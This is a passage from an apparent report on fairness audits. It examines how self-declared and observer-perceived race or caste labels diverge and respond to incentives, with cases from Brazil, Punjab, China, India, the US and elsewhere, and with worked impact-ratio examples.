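Ferreira and Bussinguer (2024) set up a panel to find out how many of the winners would pass one. Their paper, *Autodeclaração racial e efetividade da política pública de ação afirmativa*, appeared in *Estudos Eleitorais*, the electoral court's journal. It covered all 141 people who had declared themselves preto or pardo and won seats in Congress in 2022, 135 as federal deputies and six as senators. Five evaluators from three regions, with experience or training in racial equality, classified each politician as white, pardo, preto or other from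 the official electronic ballot photograph, using an online form, and the majority decided.

The panel confirmed 26 of the 135 deputies who had declared themselves negros. By its count, negros held 5.1% of the seats in the Chamber of Deputies, compared with 26.3% by self-declaration. In the Senate, the panel counted three negros, compared with six by self-declaration.

Of the 109 deputies it did not confirm, the panel classified 108 as white and one as "other". Of those 108, 102 had declared themselves pardo and six preto. The evaluators were unanimous about 76 of the 108. If a rejection had required a unanimous vote, about 58 deputies would have kept their classification, and negros would have held about 11% of the Chamber.

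The evaluators saw only photographs, which lighting, make-up and editing can change, and Ferreira and Bussinguer say that meeting people in person would have been better. All five evaluators declared themselves negro, whereas the official rules require a panel of mixed colour. A more serious problem is that the panel saw only politicians who had declared themselves negro, so its judgements could only lower the count. The study could not have found any self-declared white deputies whom the panel would have seen as pardo.

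A larger study, Almeida's *Entre o espelho e a fotografia* (2025), avoids that last problem. It compared the declared race of candidates for the Chamber in 2014, 2018 and 2022 with the race student classifiers assigned them from photographs. The two methods agreed to a considerable extent, but the students counted more white candidates, mainly because they classified many declared pardos as white. So the direction of Ferreira and Bussinguer's result is probably right, but much of the drop they found may be due to their study's design.

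Ferreira and Bussinguer take the mismatch as evidence that self-declaration alone lets the money go to the wrong people, through fraud or through a misunderstanding of how race works in Brazil. But Almeida found that it seemed to reflect regional differences more than strategic declarations. A person whom neighbours see as pardo in one state may look white to an evaluator from another. A panel's vote can't distinguish this person from someone who lied, which is one reason not to treat everyone a panel rejects as a fraud.

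### Do panels change what they measure?

When a state ties benefits to its racial categories, people may start to describe themselves in those categories. Bailey, Fialho and Loveman (2018) tested this in *How States Make Race* with two large Brazilian surveys, one from 1995, before quotas, and one from 2008, after they had spread. Both surveys asked people to describe their race in their own words and then to choose from the official list. In 2008 people were more likely to use the official term unprompted. The surveys can't prove that quotas caused the change, since black activists were also promoting racial identity in those years. But the word "pardo" on a form probably doesn't mean quite the same to applicants now as it did in 1995.

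Moraes Silva and colleagues argue that the panels work against what black activists had sought for decades. Activists had urged people of African descent to stop passing as white, and welcomed every increase in the number who called themselves preto or pardo. Panels now tell some of those people that they are not black enough. The researchers also worry that panels reduce race to physical appearance, judged by strangers without regard to family or place, and racism to what happens to individuals because of their looks, which leaves out the disadvantages that families pass down.

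Panels may also discourage people from applying. One study found that fewer applicants to a southern university declared themselves preto or pardo after it introduced panels. In Rio de Janeiro, 279 of the 1,549 applicants due to appear before the panel never came. Some were presumably white applicants who expected to fail, whom the panels are meant to deter. Others may have been poor, light-skinned pardos who were unsure whether they would count. Nobody has good figures for how many were in each group.

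Letting candidates speak favours people who know what to say, though it might seem kinder than inspecting them in silence, which several have described as degrading. An early panel accepted a blonde, light-skinned woman after she said she had needed to straighten her hair to get a sales job. Applicants who looked much the same but had no such story might have failed.

Moraes Silva and colleagues still support panels, and the case for them is strong where places are scarce. Without checks, a white applicant can take a reserved place at no risk, usually from someone the quota was meant to help. Black students demanded the checks. The checks mainly harm light-skinned pardos, and a rule that requires near-unanimity, written reasons and a proper appeal would reduce that harm. Some people would still lose a place because a panel of five strangers disagreed with them about their race.

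### Declared race or perceived race?

Because an audit does not allocate places, it can record how observers perceive people's race without overruling how those people identify themselves. It can then measure gaps by declared race and by perceived race separately, because they measure different things.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job in Brazil. 600 declare themselves white and 400 negro, but observers see 100 of the 400 as white. One employer's interviewers respond to looks and select 50% of the applicants they see as white and 39% of those they see as negro. Another employer uses software that has no information about applicants' looks but marks down applications that mention things like black student groups, so it selects 50% of the applicants who declare themselves white and 39% of those who declare themselves negro.

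| | Impact ratio by declared race | Impact ratio by perceived race |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewers who respond to looks | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Software that responds to what applicants write | 0.78 | 0.81 |

With the threshold at 0.80, each employer fails only on the measure that matches how it discriminates. An auditor who knows only the declared race would clear the interviewers, and one who knows only the perceived race would clear the software.

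In the real data, gaps tend to be wider by perceived race. Almeida found larger differences in schooling, wealth and campaign money between white and nonwhite candidates when the students classified them, and Telles and Lim found the same for pay. This could be because Brazilians discriminate by appearance, or because observers are quicker to see a prosperous, well-dressed person as white, in which case the label partly measures the outcome. An auditor can reduce this second problem by showing observers only a plain photograph taken before the decision.

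An audit of perceived race needs observers to classify every applicant. Existing panel records would be a poor substitute because they cover only people who claimed a quota place, so they omit people who declared themselves white but whom employers treat as black. The audit should also keep each observer's vote, because a majority verdict records a 3–2 split and a unanimous vote as the same result.

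A company that picks its own observers could also abuse that choice by trying several sets of observers and keeping the one that produces the smallest gap.

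## Do people change their declared group when it pays?

Self-declaration is the cheapest way to label people for an audit. The usual objection is that people will claim whichever group brings a reward, and some do. In the two studies with the clearest designs, from colonial Punjab and modern China, benefits changed the labels of roughly 7 or 8 in 100 people who stood to gain. That is enough to change an audit's verdict, but most people who stood to gain did not change their label in response.

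### When switching pays

Suppose a person is deciding whether to declare group g, whose members receive a benefit. In a simple model, the declaration pays if:

a × B > S + C + (1 − a) × F

B is the value of the benefit, and a is the chance that officials accept the claim. S is stigma, which covers other people's disapproval and the discomfort of using a label that feels false. C is the cost of proof, such as collecting documents or travelling to a panel, and F is the punishment for a rejected claim. Solving for a gives the chance of acceptance above which a claim is worth making:

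a > (S + C + F) / (B + F)

Suppose a reserved university place is worth 100 to an applicant. Claiming membership of the eligible group subtracts 10 for stigma and 10 for the effort of proving it, whether or not the claim succeeds, and a rejection subtracts another 20. The applicant then gains on average from making the claim if its chance of success is above one in three. If the place is worth only 50, the chance has to be above 57%.

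The people most likely to switch are therefore those near the boundary, whom officials might place in either group. For them, acceptance can be a matter of chance. The Brazilian Report (2022) notes that when Brazilian federal universities first introduced quotas, one young man was accepted as black and his identical twin was not.

Some people also gain more from switching than others. Suppose an ordinary place requires 700 marks and a reserved one 620. Switching makes no difference to an applicant with 750 marks, who gets in anyway, or to one with 550, who misses out either way, but it can get an applicant with 660 a place. If the favoured group has had worse schools, outsiders with 660 marks are probably better off than most of its members. Money also makes membership easier to prove, because it buys lawyers and good advice. So switchers will often be better off than the group they join,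 unless people with more status to lose also feel more stigma.

A new benefit can pull people into the favoured group, but it gives nobody a reason to leave. If many people leave at the same time, something else is the cause, such as recording errors, growing stigma or a change in how people see themselves. Some people are proud of a label and will declare it without any benefit, so a political movement that makes a label respectable can raise the count, as can a government that attaches money to it.

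### Land, children and university places

In 1901 the British administration in Punjab restricted the sale of farmland. It worried that farmers were losing their land to moneylenders, and that this would cause unrest in a province where the army recruited many of its soldiers. Members of listed "agricultural castes" could transfer land only to one another, which shut almost everyone else out of the market. From 1902 the government also used the list to decide who could receive plots in its newly irrigated colonies.

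Cassan (2015), in *Identity-Based Policies and Identity Manipulation*, used census figures from 1881 to 1921 to measure how people changed their declared caste in response to the law. As Cassan's 2013 working paper explains, the method tracks 86 caste groups by district and compares how fast listed and unlisted castes grew before and after the law. It also uses Punjab's princely states, where the law did not apply, as a comparison. After 1901 the listed and unlisted populations diverged by more than migration and changes in birth and death rates could explain.

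Cassan estimates that within 20 years 7.5% of the people with a reason to change caste had done so, and that they obtained between 3.9% and 8.2% of the land the government distributed. Switching was more common in districts where agricultural status brought extra benefits, as the model predicts. Official reports from the time mention "menials that have acquired money" trying to register as agricultural so that they could buy land. This also fits the prediction about better-off switchers, but the census gives only totals, so it can't show how rich the typical switcher was.

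In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 7.5% of group A would be 45 people. If those 45 moved to B2 and the tool had selected 34 of them, the move would be enough to hide the tool's failing ratio.

China offers a cleaner test of whether benefits outweigh stigma. Parents from different ethnic groups may register a child under either parent's ethnicity, so nobody has to lie, prove anything or risk punishment. By custom, the child takes the father's ethnicity. From around 1980, provinces gave minorities benefits that the Han majority did not get, including looser limits on the number of children and extra marks in college entrance exams.

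Jia and Persson (2019), in *Individual vs. Social Motives in Identity Choice*, used census records of children born between 1970 and 2005. Among children with a Han father and a minority mother, 41% of those born before 1980 were recorded with the mother's ethnicity, compared with 49% of those born later. After allowing for differences between places, they found that the one-child policy, which was stricter for Han families, raised this share by 7.8 percentage points. The increase began only after the policy took effect.

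The effect depended on local custom. It was 10.3 points in areas where fewer than half of such couples had broken with custom in the early 1970s, and 3.1 points elsewhere. Jia and Persson argue that where few couples break the custom, each new one makes it less shameful for the next. Where most already do, they argue, those who still follow it gain some honour, so a benefit is less likely to change their minds. One Han father wrote online that he had refused a police officer's advice to register his child as a minority to gain exam marks, because he wanted the child to succeed on ability. An auditor can't assume that the same benefit will distort labels equally in two regions.

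Brazil's university quotas are closer to the cases an auditor would meet. The University of Brasília reserved 20% of its places for students who declared themselves black. Francis and Tannuri-Pianto (2013), in *Endogenous Race in Brazil*, surveyed students there and sorted them into five equal groups by skin tone. After the quotas began, students in the darkest two groups were less likely to call themselves white. The second-darkest group was more likely to say pardo, and the darkest preto. Francis-Tan and Tannuri-Pianto (2015), in *Inside the Black Box*, surveyed them again after college and found that the shift had lasted.

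Officials would have accepted these students most readily, but these students also had the best claim to the label. The quotas also gave dark-skinned students who already identified as black a better chance of admission, so part of the difference may come from a change in the student body. There is no sign that richer students claimed the quota in large numbers, since at any given skin tone they chose lighter labels than poorer students did.

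The economists Antman and Duncan found that after some American states banned affirmative action, people of mixed ancestry became less likely to identify with a minority group that the policy had favoured. Those with Asian ancestry, who had reason to think that declaring it had hurt them, became more likely to do so. Because the two groups moved in opposite directions, each in line with its incentives, the shifts are hard to attribute to a general change in racial attitudes.

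### Brazil's candidates

According to the TSE, Brazil's national electoral court, public funds were not linked to a candidate's race in 2018. In 2020 the court told parties to share their public campaign money in proportion to the number of negro candidates. Under a 2021 constitutional amendment, votes for negro candidates to the Chamber of Deputies in elections from 2022 to 2030 count twice when officials calculate each party's future funding.

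The rule changed again for 2026, and parties must now give at least 30% of campaign money to negro candidates. According to NovoEste's *Candidaturas negras avançam e se aproximam de perfil racial do país* (2026), this is a step backwards for many of these candidates, because a party whose candidates were half negro used to owe them half the money. But the rule gives party leaders a new reason to care how candidates declare their race, since the large sums they already plan to spend on a favourite count towards the 30% only if he declares himself pardo or preto.

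Miguel cites a count by the broadcaster Deutsche Welle of about 13,700 candidates who had run before, of whom 2,136 (15.6%) had changed their declared colour or race. The largest group, 828 people, went from white to pardo, but 596 went from pardo to white. Another 287 went from pardo to preto and 271 from preto to pardo, which makes no difference to the money.

The table compares this with two other sets of records. Muniz and Bailey used the employment survey, in which respondents gained nothing from their answers. CNN (2021) reported the figures for the 2020 municipal elections.

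| Records | Towards pardo or preto | Towards white | Share moving towards pardo or preto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment survey, 2002–2012 | 7.93% of people | 8.08% of people | 50% |
| Municipal candidates, 2020 | over 17,300 | about 14,500 | 54% |
| Repeat candidates, 2026 (white and pardo only) | 828 | 596 | 58% |

About one in ten repeat candidates switched between white and pardo, a smaller share than switched between white and nonwhite in the employment survey in just nine months. A changed declaration is therefore weak evidence of fraud. The imbalance between the two directions is better evidence that something is leading candidates to switch one way. If each switch in 2026 had been equally likely to go in either direction, a split of 828 to 596 would almost never have occurred by chance.

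If we take the 596 as the number of changes that would happen without any reward, the reward explains at most the other 232, or 28% of the moves from white to pardo. This estimate is rough. Some of the 596 may have claimed to be pardo in 2022 for the money and changed back when people objected, in which case the rules drew in more than 232 people over the years. Sincere changes of identity could also account for some or all of the 232.

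Money can't explain many of the changes in the older records. Of the 124 members of Congress elected in 2018 as black or mixed-race, 43 changed their record to white on taking office, according to The Brazilian Report. One of them, the former speaker Rodrigo Maia, blamed a mistake in his registration. Flávio Dino, now a Supreme Court judge, declared himself white in 2014 and pardo in 2018, when neither label affected funding. In the state of Goiás, O Popular (2020) found that 36.1% of 5,650 repeat candidates had changed their declaration since 2016, and that more had left pardo than had left white. A provisional court ruling brought the funding rule into force in 2020.

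Some candidates have also disputed the race recorded for them. A council candidate in Porto Alegre told CNN that her old party had recorded her as white against her wishes. *Deputado se diz "preto" em registro de candidatura* (Macia, 2026) describes a federal deputy who was registered as white in 2018, pardo in 2022 and preto in 2026. He said the 2026 entry was a typing error and asked the court to correct it.

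The deterrents in the model also appear in real cases. Terra's *Após polêmica por se autodeclarar pardo, ACM Neto muda autodeclaração racial* (2026) reports that ACM Neto, a candidate for governor of Bahia, switched from pardo to white after a controversy over his earlier declaration. PB Agora's *Três candidatos da PB mudam autodeclaração de cor* (2026) reports that electoral officials in Paraíba notified three candidates that they would have to explain their changes. Neither public controversy nor having to explain a change is much of a deterrent to an unknown candidate with little to lose, and neither involves a panel.

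More attention goes to the 1,331 candidates for the Chamber whom researchers classified as white although they had declared themselves preto or pardo (Jornal de Brasília, *Um em cada três candidatos à Câmara se declara preto ou pardo*, 2026). This figure shows that declared and perceived race differ, as Almeida's student classifiers had already found for earlier elections, but it is weak evidence on whether people changed their answers for money. Even if all 828 candidates who went from white to pardo had been running for the Chamber, at least 503 of the 1,331 would not be among them, and many of these may have called themselves pardo all their lives.

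### Opportunism or a change of identity?

The main rival explanation is that Brazilians have come to see themselves differently. De Micheli (2020), in *Racial Reclassification and Political Identity Formation*, argues that expanded schooling exposed poorer Brazilians to new information, new social networks and the labour market, and that many then came to see race in political terms and chose to call themselves black. De Micheli draws on interviews, national surveys, census data over time and survey experiments.

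*Race and color in contemporary Brazil, political opportunism and historical trends* dates the decline in the white share of the population from 1991, about ten years before the first university quotas. Quotas therefore can't have started the decline, though they may have speeded it up. The paper attributes it mainly to changing ideas about what kind of nation Brazil is.

Quotas mostly benefit people with enough schooling to apply for a university place or a public job, so both explanations predict that educated people will switch groups more. Education is therefore a poor way to distinguish between the two explanations. Freeman and colleagues found only small differences by education between 2010 and 2023, which fits neither explanation well.

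A better test comes from six national surveys of 8,804 people in Brazil, in which interviewers rated each respondent's face against a palette of 11 skin tones that the respondent did not see. From 2010 to 2023, the share who called themselves black (preto) rose from 8% to 31% among people with medium skin and from 56% to 74% among people with dark skin. Most of the people behind this increase would otherwise have said pardo (brown or mixed-race). Brazil's quotas treat pardos and pretos alike, so they gained little or nothing by choosing preto. A few may have hoped that a panel would find "preto" more convincing, but that hardly explains a shift of this size.

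Light-skinned people had the most to gain, because they were choosing between white and pardo. The share who chose pardo rose from 22% to 38%, but interviewers had also begun to rate more people as light-skinned. When the researchers corrected for this, the rise was only from 30% to 35%, so light-skinned people moved the least despite their stronger incentive. Freeman and colleagues suggest that verification panels may have held them back, so this doesn't show how they would behave if nobody checked.

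Candidates for office may change their declared group for different reasons. Black political movements in Brazil are traditionally strongest on the left, so if they were behind candidates' changes, left-wing candidates should switch more often. Inesc (2026), a Brazilian research institute, sorted the candidates by party ideology. According to NovoEste, white candidates had switched to pardo at similar rates across the spectrum, with 11.2% on the right, 11.6% in the centre and 11.7% on the left. An Inesc adviser suggested a third motive, that candidates of all ideologies want to appeal to black voters.

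The best way to distinguish sincere changes from opportunistic ones would be to compare the same person's answers on two forms completed at about the same time, only one of which carries a benefit. Someone who had come to see herself as black would say so on both, while an opportunist would say so only on the form with the benefit. Researchers could also compare people who can use a quota with similar people who can't. Pupils at private schools, for example, are not eligible for the reserved places at Brazil's federal universities. If they changed their declared race as much as public-school pupils did, the quota would be an unlikely cause.

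It also helps to know whether people keep the label after they have received the benefit. The Brasília students mostly kept it, although some may have been hoping for public jobs, which were acquiring quotas of their own. A person can also claim a label to get a place and later come to believe in it. Francis-Tan and Tannuri-Pianto conclude that the quota helped to change the boundary between racial groups. If so, there may be no clear answer to whether a switch was sincere or strategic.

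### When it pays not to claim

A benefit can also lead people to hide a label they are entitled to. The economists Aygün and Bó showed that, under the admission rule Brazil's federal universities adopted after 2012, an applicant could sometimes do better by not claiming a quota.

*Racial and income-based affirmative action in higher education admissions* (Zeidan, Almeida and colleagues, 2023), a survey that Bó co-wrote, describes how the rule worked. Each course reserved half its places for pupils from public schools, and half of those for pupils from poorer families. Within each part, some places were reserved for black, mixed-race and indigenous applicants, and places were further divided by disability. Applicants had to say which places they were competing for and could leave any of these characteristics unclaimed.

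Suppose a course has 25 places for poorer pupils from public schools, of which 13 are for *negro* and indigenous applicants. If 130 people compete for those 13 places and 48 compete for the other 12, one in ten gets a place in the first pool and one in four in the second. With similar applicants in both pools, the first will have the higher cut-off, say 640 marks against 610. A black pupil with 620 marks is admitted if she claims only her income and school. If she also claims the racial quota, the university rejects her while admitting a white pupil with 612 marks and the same background.

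An auditor who took race labels from applicants' own claims would get a distorted result. If a successful black applicant leaves out her race, she is recorded as not black. Each such case lowers the recorded success rate of black applicants and raises everyone else's, so the gap looks larger than it is. Successful white applicants who falsely claim to be black produce the opposite error, and an admissions file could contain both.

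Aygün and Bó proposed a different selection rule under which, in a wide range of cases, applicants gain nothing by withholding a claim. An auditor usually can't change the admission rule, but can ask for race in a separate question that doesn't affect admission.

### Does an audit create the same incentive?

If an employer collects labels only for an audit and keeps them away from the people and software making the decision, nobody in the model has a material reason to claim a false label. Stigma or pride attached to each answer, ordinary mistakes, and the effort of filling in a form can still affect what people declare.

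Applicants who suspect that a recruiter will see which group they declare may expect it to help or hurt them, and will answer or leave the question blank accordingly. Asking after the decision would remove the suspicion, but it would leave the group of too many rejected applicants unrecorded. It is better to ask everyone when they apply and have a third party hold the answers.

Labels from other sources are also subject to incentives, because quota certificates, candidate registrations and admission claims all record what people said when something was at stake. Incentives can affect even a record that confers no benefit itself. The Punjab census gave nobody any land, yet people changed the caste they reported to it, partly in the hope of getting onto the agricultural list. Likewise, in a country with quotas, some applicants may give an auditor the same answer they gave when claiming a quota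 benefit, for fear that someone will compare the two.

An audit can also benefit a group as a whole. A bad result may lead to a lawsuit or a redesigned tool, so an organisation that represents the group has some reason to encourage members to declare themselves. A single applicant has almost no effect on the result and so has little reason to lie to change it. That changes if the developer later uses the same labels to decide who gets the job, as happens when a fairness measure becomes a constraint. Each applicant's label then affects their own chances, and the next round of applicants may well know this.

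## What happens to an audit when the census categories are disputed?

A company that records its applicants' groups can calculate impact ratios without census data. But it has probably copied its list of groups from a census, and many audits need census figures for other reasons. If a government rewrites its census questions or stops asking them, some audits will give different results and others will become impossible.

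### What an audit takes from a census

The category list is the most obvious thing audits borrow. New York's list, for example, follows the same federal race standard as the US census.

Some audits also need a benchmark population. Software that decides who sees a job advert chooses from everyone in an area who might be interested, so there are no applicants to count. To work out a group's selection rate, the auditor must know how many of its members live in the area, and usually only a census can supply that number.

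Proxy inference needs more detailed tables. The standard US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses one table that gives the racial make-up of people with each surname and another that shows where members of each race live. For a person with surname s living in area g:

P(group | s, g) ∝ P(group | s) × P(g | group)

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. One neighbourhood is home to 1 in 1,000 of the country's A's and 4 in 1,000 of its B's. The weights are 0.6 × 1 for A and 0.4 × 4 for B, so a resident with this surname has a 1.6 / 2.2, or 73%, chance of belonging to B. Software can guess race this way for people who never stated it, but only because millions of others stated theirs in a census.

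India has published no population figures for most castes since 1931, so an auditor there has no up-to-date official benchmark for OBCs.

### India's open question

The 2027 census could fill that gap. On 14 August 2026 the government notified the 40 questions that enumerators will ask, and Question 10 reads "Scheduled Caste (SC)/Scheduled Tribe (ST)/Caste". Sharma explains that people outside the two scheduled lists can name any caste or sub-caste. Ranjan (2026) writes in *Census 2027* that the enumerator records the answer word for word.

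Bhardwaj (2026), in *Is Caste Census Only In Name?*, reports that Congress, the main opposition party, had expected enumerators to carry a list of castes for each state, as they did in the state-run surveys in Bihar and Telangana, and respondents to tick the right entry. Jairam Ramesh, a Congress general secretary, called the method chosen instead "deliberately flawed".

Asking people to choose their caste from a list would give much cleaner data than an open question, but India has no single national list of castes. Someone would have to write one, and any community left off it would be counted as "other". An open question lets officials postpone that decision until after the count, when far fewer people will be paying attention.

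Pronab Sen, a former chief statistician, told Ranjan that he would have preferred a single column with four options: SC, ST, OBC and others. Those answers would be easy to tabulate, but they would bring back the single OBC category that hid how unevenly the reserved places were shared. People would also have to know their own legal category.

The OBC Federation of India asked the Supreme Court to order a drop-down menu of OBC castes for Census 2027. The court refused on 28 October 2026 because it regarded the matter as a policy decision, according to The New Indian Express's *SC declines plea for pre-loaded OBC caste menu in Census 2027* (2026). The court sent the petition to the census commissioner, who can still consider the request.

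If the commissioner adopted a menu now for the areas still to be counted, one census would contain caste data from two different methods. The Pioneer's *Census 2027 to collect caste details for first time* (2026) gives 1 to 30 September as the dates for counting people in Ladakh and other snow-bound areas, with the rest of the country to follow in 2027.

### Why nobody has seen the 2011 caste data

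In 2011 the Indian government ran a separate Socio-Economic and Caste Census, which let people state their caste freely. It released the economic data but never the caste data.

Chandramouli (2026), in *Before and after popping the caste question in Census*, blames the lack of settled coding rules. People gave surnames, clans, sects and occupations as well as castes, in many spellings, and officials found the answers extremely hard to sort. Chandramouli was India's census commissioner at the time and so had inside knowledge, but also had a reason to blame the method.

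Even the number of different answers is unclear. Chandramouli writes of "several lakh" (a lakh is 100,000), while Sen says India has more than 4 million castes and sub-castes. In 2021 the government told the Supreme Court that the 2011 count had found about 4.6 million castes, compared with 4,147 in the 1931 census. Sen's figure probably comes from the same count. If so, it is the number of different answers people gave, with misspellings counted as separate castes.

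### How answers become groups

Officials have to make choices to turn these answers into statistics, and several of those choices would affect who counts as an OBC.

Auditors start by merging different spellings of the same group name, and this can mean taking a side in a political dispute. The Kudmi Mahatos of Jharkhand, West Bengal and Odisha campaign for tribal status and insist that they are a separate people from the Kurmis, a large OBC farming caste in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh. If a coder treats "Kudmi" as a misspelling of "Kurmi", the audit will have no separate results for the Kudmis.

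Some census answers are not castes. In Maharashtra, "Patil" was the title of a village headman, and families from several castes now use it as a surname. A coder can assign everyone who answers "Patil" to the caste that most often uses the name locally, classify them by the rest of their household's answers, or leave them unclassified. Each choice gives a different count of Marathas, whose campaign for OBC status depends partly on the size of their population.

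Officials then match each caste to a legal category, which can depend on the state and the person's religion. So a coder who reads the name of a Dalit caste on a Christian's form has to decide whether to classify the person by caste or by the law.

Finally, the government decides what to publish. It can combine small castes into an "others" row, or withhold the whole table, as it did after 2011.

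An invented example shows how much these choices matter. In a district of 1,000 adults, 300 name a caste exactly as it appears on the central OBC list, and another 100 misspell the name of a caste on that list. Eighty give a surname that both listed and unlisted castes use, and 60 name a caste on the state's OBC list but not the central one. The other 460 clearly belong to none of these groups.

A company's software shows a job advert to 200 of the 1,000 adults. The company asks these 200 for their caste certificates and finds that 72 are OBC. The table shows the results as the census office adds each set of answers to the OBC total.

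| Answers that the census office counts as OBC | OBC adults | OBC selection rate | Rate for everyone else | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches only | 300 | 24.0% | 18.3% | 0.76 (everyone else) |
| Plus misspellings | 400 | 18.0% | 21.3% | 0.84 (OBC) |
| Plus shared surnames | 480 | 15.0% | 24.6% | 0.61 (OBC) |
| Plus castes on the state list | 540 | 13.3% | 27.8% | 0.48 (OBC) |

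The software showed the advert to the same 200 people every time. The software appears to discriminate against everyone except OBCs with the strictest coding, and heavily against OBCs with the loosest.

A real census office would probably avoid both extremes. The trouble arises partly because the company labels people by certificate, while the census office labels them by their answers to the census question. An auditor could reduce the mismatch by asking the 200 people that question and coding their answers by the census office's rules.

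Chandramouli mainly recommends settling and testing the coding rules before the count. This would also make the rules harder to manipulate, because once the answers are in, officials can see how each rule changes the OBC share of the population. A high share would strengthen demands for a larger quota.

The legal scholar Baudh (2026) argues in *Census 2027 will count caste* that the data won't be usable, and that people in the OBC and general categories will remain unseen. That may be too pessimistic. Most people probably belong to castes with well-known names, which officials could code even if they never sorted out the rest, and an auditor could make good use of figures for the largest castes. Small communities that have won no reserved places are most likely to get lost in the data.

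Enumerators will also ask for people's voter ID, passport and Aadhaar (India's biometric identity scheme) numbers, so some people may stick to what their caste certificates say, and others may refuse to answer. Chandramouli wants Parliament to pass a law defining who may use the caste data and for what purpose. Such a law could determine whether auditors may use it.

### The US race standard

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decides which racial categories US federal agencies must use. Until 2024, agencies asked people whether they were Hispanic and asked their race separately. OMB (2024) replaced these with a single "race and/or ethnicity" question that lets people select multiple answers. It also added a Middle Eastern or North African category for people whom the government had counted as white.

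The old, separate questions on race and Hispanic origin worked badly for Hispanic people. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of those who identified as Hispanic either gave no race or appeared only under "some other race". When census officials tested a combined question in 2015 on a sample of 1.2 million homes, far fewer Hispanic people chose "some other race".

The main objection came from Afro-Latinos, who feared that many of them would tick only "Hispanic" and no longer be counted as black. The 2015 test found no significant difference in their numbers between the two formats. But in a smaller set of interviews, about half of the Afro-Latino participants ticked only "Hispanic", although they had chosen both "Hispanic" and "black" when researchers recruited them. Rosa Miller, the black Cuban New Yorker in the earlier example, could therefore be counted in one group or both, depending on how she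 felt that day.

If she ticks both, the auditor needs a rule for counting her. Under federal guidance from 2000, someone who ticked white and one minority race counted as a member of that minority for civil rights enforcement. OMB withdrew that guidance in the same 2024 notice.

The boundary of the new category is also disputed. Some members of the public wanted it to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese people by name. OMB decided against this because most people with those origins had not chosen the category in the 2015 test. The test is a sensible way to find out how people see themselves, but it doesn't show how others treat them. A hiring tool that marks down Iranian surnames might well mark down Armenian ones.

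The 2024 standard is still officially in force, but the government has done little to apply it. OMB (2025) postponed the deadline for changing federal forms to 28 September 2029. Agencies, including the EEOC, now have until March 2027 just to submit their action plans, according to NT Lakis' *OMB delays agencies' race and ethnicity action plans to March 2027*. In May 2026 the Census Bureau stopped work on adding the new question to its largest survey, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). The bureau used the old questions in its 2026 test for the next census.

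An audit under the old list can therefore miss discrimination against Middle Eastern applicants and hide gaps affecting other groups. Suppose a tool selects 475 of 950 white applicants (50%), 10 of 50 Middle Eastern applicants (20%) and 79 of 200 black applicants (39.5%). If the auditor counts the three groups separately, the impact ratio is 0.40 for Middle Eastern applicants and 0.79 for black applicants, and both fail the four-fifths rule. If the auditor counts the Middle Eastern applicants as white, the white selection rate falls to 48.5%, the impact ratio for black applicants rises to 0.81, and the tool passes.

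The new category would not always solve this in New York. About 3.5 million people in the United States reported Middle Eastern or North African origins in the 2020 census, roughly 1% of the population. If an applicant pool matched the national population, the group's share would fall below the city's 2% threshold, and the auditor could leave out its impact ratio.

### A US census without race

On 10 September 2026 the Census Bureau went further and proposed to drop race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. The US census has included race since the first count in 1790. According to the Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), the constitution requires the census only to share out seats in Congress, so the census should be "colorblind".

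Michigan Public expects legal challenges to the plan and notes that a new president could reverse it in 2029. Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the proposal, reports that the public submitted 149,928 comments before the consultation closed on 2 November. The bureau has until 1 April 2027 to tell Congress which topics the census will cover.

If the census drops its race questions, audits that infer race from surnames and addresses would suffer most, while audits based on applicants' own answers could continue as before. The American Community Survey, a large yearly sample, could still show roughly where each racial group lives if it keeps its race questions, but it includes too few people with rare surnames to replace the census surname table. Auditors would have to keep using old tables, which would become less accurate as immigration and intermarriage changed the racial makeup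 of each surname.

Companies that estimate their customers' race would have the same difficulty. The Insights Association warns in *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026) that the change would "hobble" market research, though as the industry's trade body it has an interest in the data.

### Moreno, pardo or negro?

Brazil's census has recorded people's colour for most of the country's modern history, but Brazilians disagree about the words. The census offers white, preto (black), pardo (brown), yellow and indigenous. Many people prefer moreno, an everyday word for anyone from a tanned white person to someone with quite dark skin. When the statistics office let people describe their colour freely in a 1976 survey, it collected more than 130 terms. A handful of these covered most of the population, so coding the answers would be far easier than in India.

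Black activists have long opposed *moreno* because they think it blurs racial inequality, and they prefer *negro*. Some mixed-race activists, especially in the Amazon, object to *negro* because many *pardos* there have indigenous rather than African ancestry.

In the 2022 census, 45.3% of Brazilians were pardo and 10.2% preto, so about four in five people in the negro category, which combines the two, are pardo. An audit that reports only negro therefore mostly describes how pardos fare. Adding a moreno box to the census would probably draw people from the white, pardo and preto groups, so auditors could no longer compare their results with earlier ones.

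### Countries that do not count

France does not ask about race or ethnicity in its census. In 2007 its Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity may use objective facts such as birthplace, but may not rest on ethnic origin or race. This fits the French principle that the state treats all citizens alike. It also means that no official file exists for a later government to misuse, as French authorities did during the Second World War when they used registers of Jews to organise arrests.

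A French auditor can still compare people by birthplace and nationality. Since 2025 the census has also included an optional question about parents' birthplaces, which gives a benchmark for the children of immigrants. The census does not identify immigrants' grandchildren. To test a hiring tool for bias against them, the auditor could submit applications that are identical except for the name, using typically French and typically North African names.

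Lebanon's last census, in 1932, found a small Christian majority, and the country's leaders used it as the basis for dividing power among religious sects. Christians and Muslims have had equal numbers of seats in parliament since the 1989 agreement that helped end the civil war. Most observers believe that Muslims now clearly outnumber Christians, so a new census could reopen the settlement. An auditor can get a rough benchmark from the electoral rolls, which record each voter's sect but leave out children and the country's large refugee population.

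Nigeria left ethnicity and religion out of its 1991 and 2006 censuses after bitter disputes over earlier counts. This removed one reason to inflate the figures, but others remained, because a state's population affects its share of federal money. Lagos rejected its 2006 total of about 9 million and claimed more than 17 million.

Nigerian auditors can use state of origin instead, which public employers already record because the constitution requires them to share posts among the states. State of origin is only a rough guide to ethnicity, since many states contain several groups. National health surveys also record ethnicity and religion and could supply benchmarks for the larger groups.

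### Does counting harden divisions?

Many people who oppose ethnic counting fear that it sets groups against one another. Chandramouli writes that India's colonial censuses turned fluid identities into rigid categories and encouraged competition for status. In 1901 the census commissioner, Herbert Risley, tried to rank castes by social standing, and caste associations petitioned for higher positions.

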